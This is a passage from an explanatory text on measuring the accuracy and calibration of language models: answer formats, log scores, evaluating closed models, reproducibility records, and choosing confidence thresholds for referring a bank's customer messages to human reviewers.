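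Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) show in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* that the format can strongly affect such a comparison. They tested 95 open models, with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 multiple-choice questions. A language model rewrote each option as a statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris", and the researchers recorded which statement the tested model assigned the highest probability per token. They also had each model write its answer.

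Accuracy on the statements rose slowly with model size, and post-training changed it little. Accuracy on written answers started lower for many small models but rose steeply and ended far higher. It overtook accuracy on the statements at a smaller size in post-trained models than in base models. A developer who tracked only written answers might therefore think a model was learning facts when it was learning to use the format. In a check on 51 models, scoring the options within the original multiple-choice prompt gave the same pattern as written answers, so the steep rise isn't unique to generated text. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that evaluators shouldn't treat the three measurements as interchangeable.

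The developer should therefore choose a format before training and use it for every copy. The developer can add letter scoring as a second series once the model does better than chance. Differences measured within a format are often more stable than the scores themselves. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that accuracy differed by two to three points between letters and full text, while the bias it studied was almost the same in both.

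The log score can show progress that doesn't change accuracy. If the correct answer's probability rises from 0.26 to 0.35 while a wrong answer stays at 0.40, accuracy stays the same, but the log score improves from 1.35 to 1.05. To make the scores reproducible, the developer should publish the prompt with its solved examples, the exact label strings including spaces, any length correction, and the labels' total probability before renormalisation.

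### Comparing closed models on open questions

A company comparing closed models on 1,000 factual questions has no answer labels to score and usually no token probabilities. Drawing 50 replies per question takes 50,000 calls per model, while asking for a stated confidence takes 1,000. The choice also depends on how the company will use the model. If customers will see one answer with a percentage, the company should test that percentage. If a program will act on answers without showing a confidence, the company can measure how often each model repeats an answer, as long as it uses the same number of replies and the same sampling settings for every model.

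A separate predictor can often distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than a general-purpose model can. *Pinocchio* (2026) trained one for closed models and compared it with Jev, the typed decision model, on 1,718 text responses. The predictor's AUROC was 0.868 and Jev's was 0.666. Jev came closest on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where it was 0.046 behind. The predictor's AUROC was lower on easy benchmarks (0.724) than on hard ones (0.840), so a single average can hide large differences between tasks.

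Such a predictor helps a company decide which answers to trust, but it doesn't show which model is better calibrated. Its probabilities depend on both the model and the predictor, so a good predictor can compensate for a model that always reports full confidence.

Providers can change or withdraw closed models, so Berriche and colleagues recommend recording the exact model identifier and the time of each run, and storing the raw replies so that others can grade them again. If a language model grades the replies, the report should give its name, prompt and settings. For calibration, readers also need the wording used to ask for a confidence or, if confidence is calculated from repeated replies, the number of replies and the rule for grouping them. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) describes a good example of such a record. For every question, it includes the prompt, raw output, extracted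 answer, correct answer, label log-probabilities and whether extraction succeeded. Unreadable answers count as wrong.

### Deciding which cases go to a person

A bank that sorts customer messages automatically might send doubtful ones to an employee. If a wrong label costs $50 on average and a human check costs $2, the bank should refer a message whenever

(1 − p) × 50 > 2,

where p is the probability that the label is correct. This means referring every message with p below 0.96. The rule assumes that the employee is always right, and it works only if p is calibrated, because the bank is multiplying it by a cost.

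If the bank instead wants a fixed accuracy, such as 98% on the messages it doesn't refer, it can sort labelled messages by confidence and find the lowest threshold that meets the target. This works even with uncalibrated confidences, provided they rank right answers above wrong ones and take enough different values to offer a choice of thresholds. Label probabilities from an open model suit this well because they take one call for single-letter labels and rarely produce ties. With a text-only model, averaging several stated confidences gives more thresholds but takes more calls. For a yes-or-no decision, Plaud and colleagues' queries can apply a threshold directly if the interface allows them.

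*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) suggests that recalibration for this purpose needs little data. It fitted a logistic regression to about 300 answers per benchmark and tested the result on about 1,000 others. For most models and benchmarks, the accuracy of answers above each confidence threshold was at least as high as the threshold itself.

The bank should likewise check its threshold on messages it didn't use to choose that threshold. Even 1,000 accepted messages give only a rough check, because at a true accuracy of 98% the standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points, so an observed accuracy of 97.5% would not be surprising. The report should give the threshold, the share of messages referred, the accuracy of the rest with its margin of error, and the number of messages behind each figure. It should also give the messages' source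 and languages, since a threshold chosen on English requests can fail in other languages, as Brom found.
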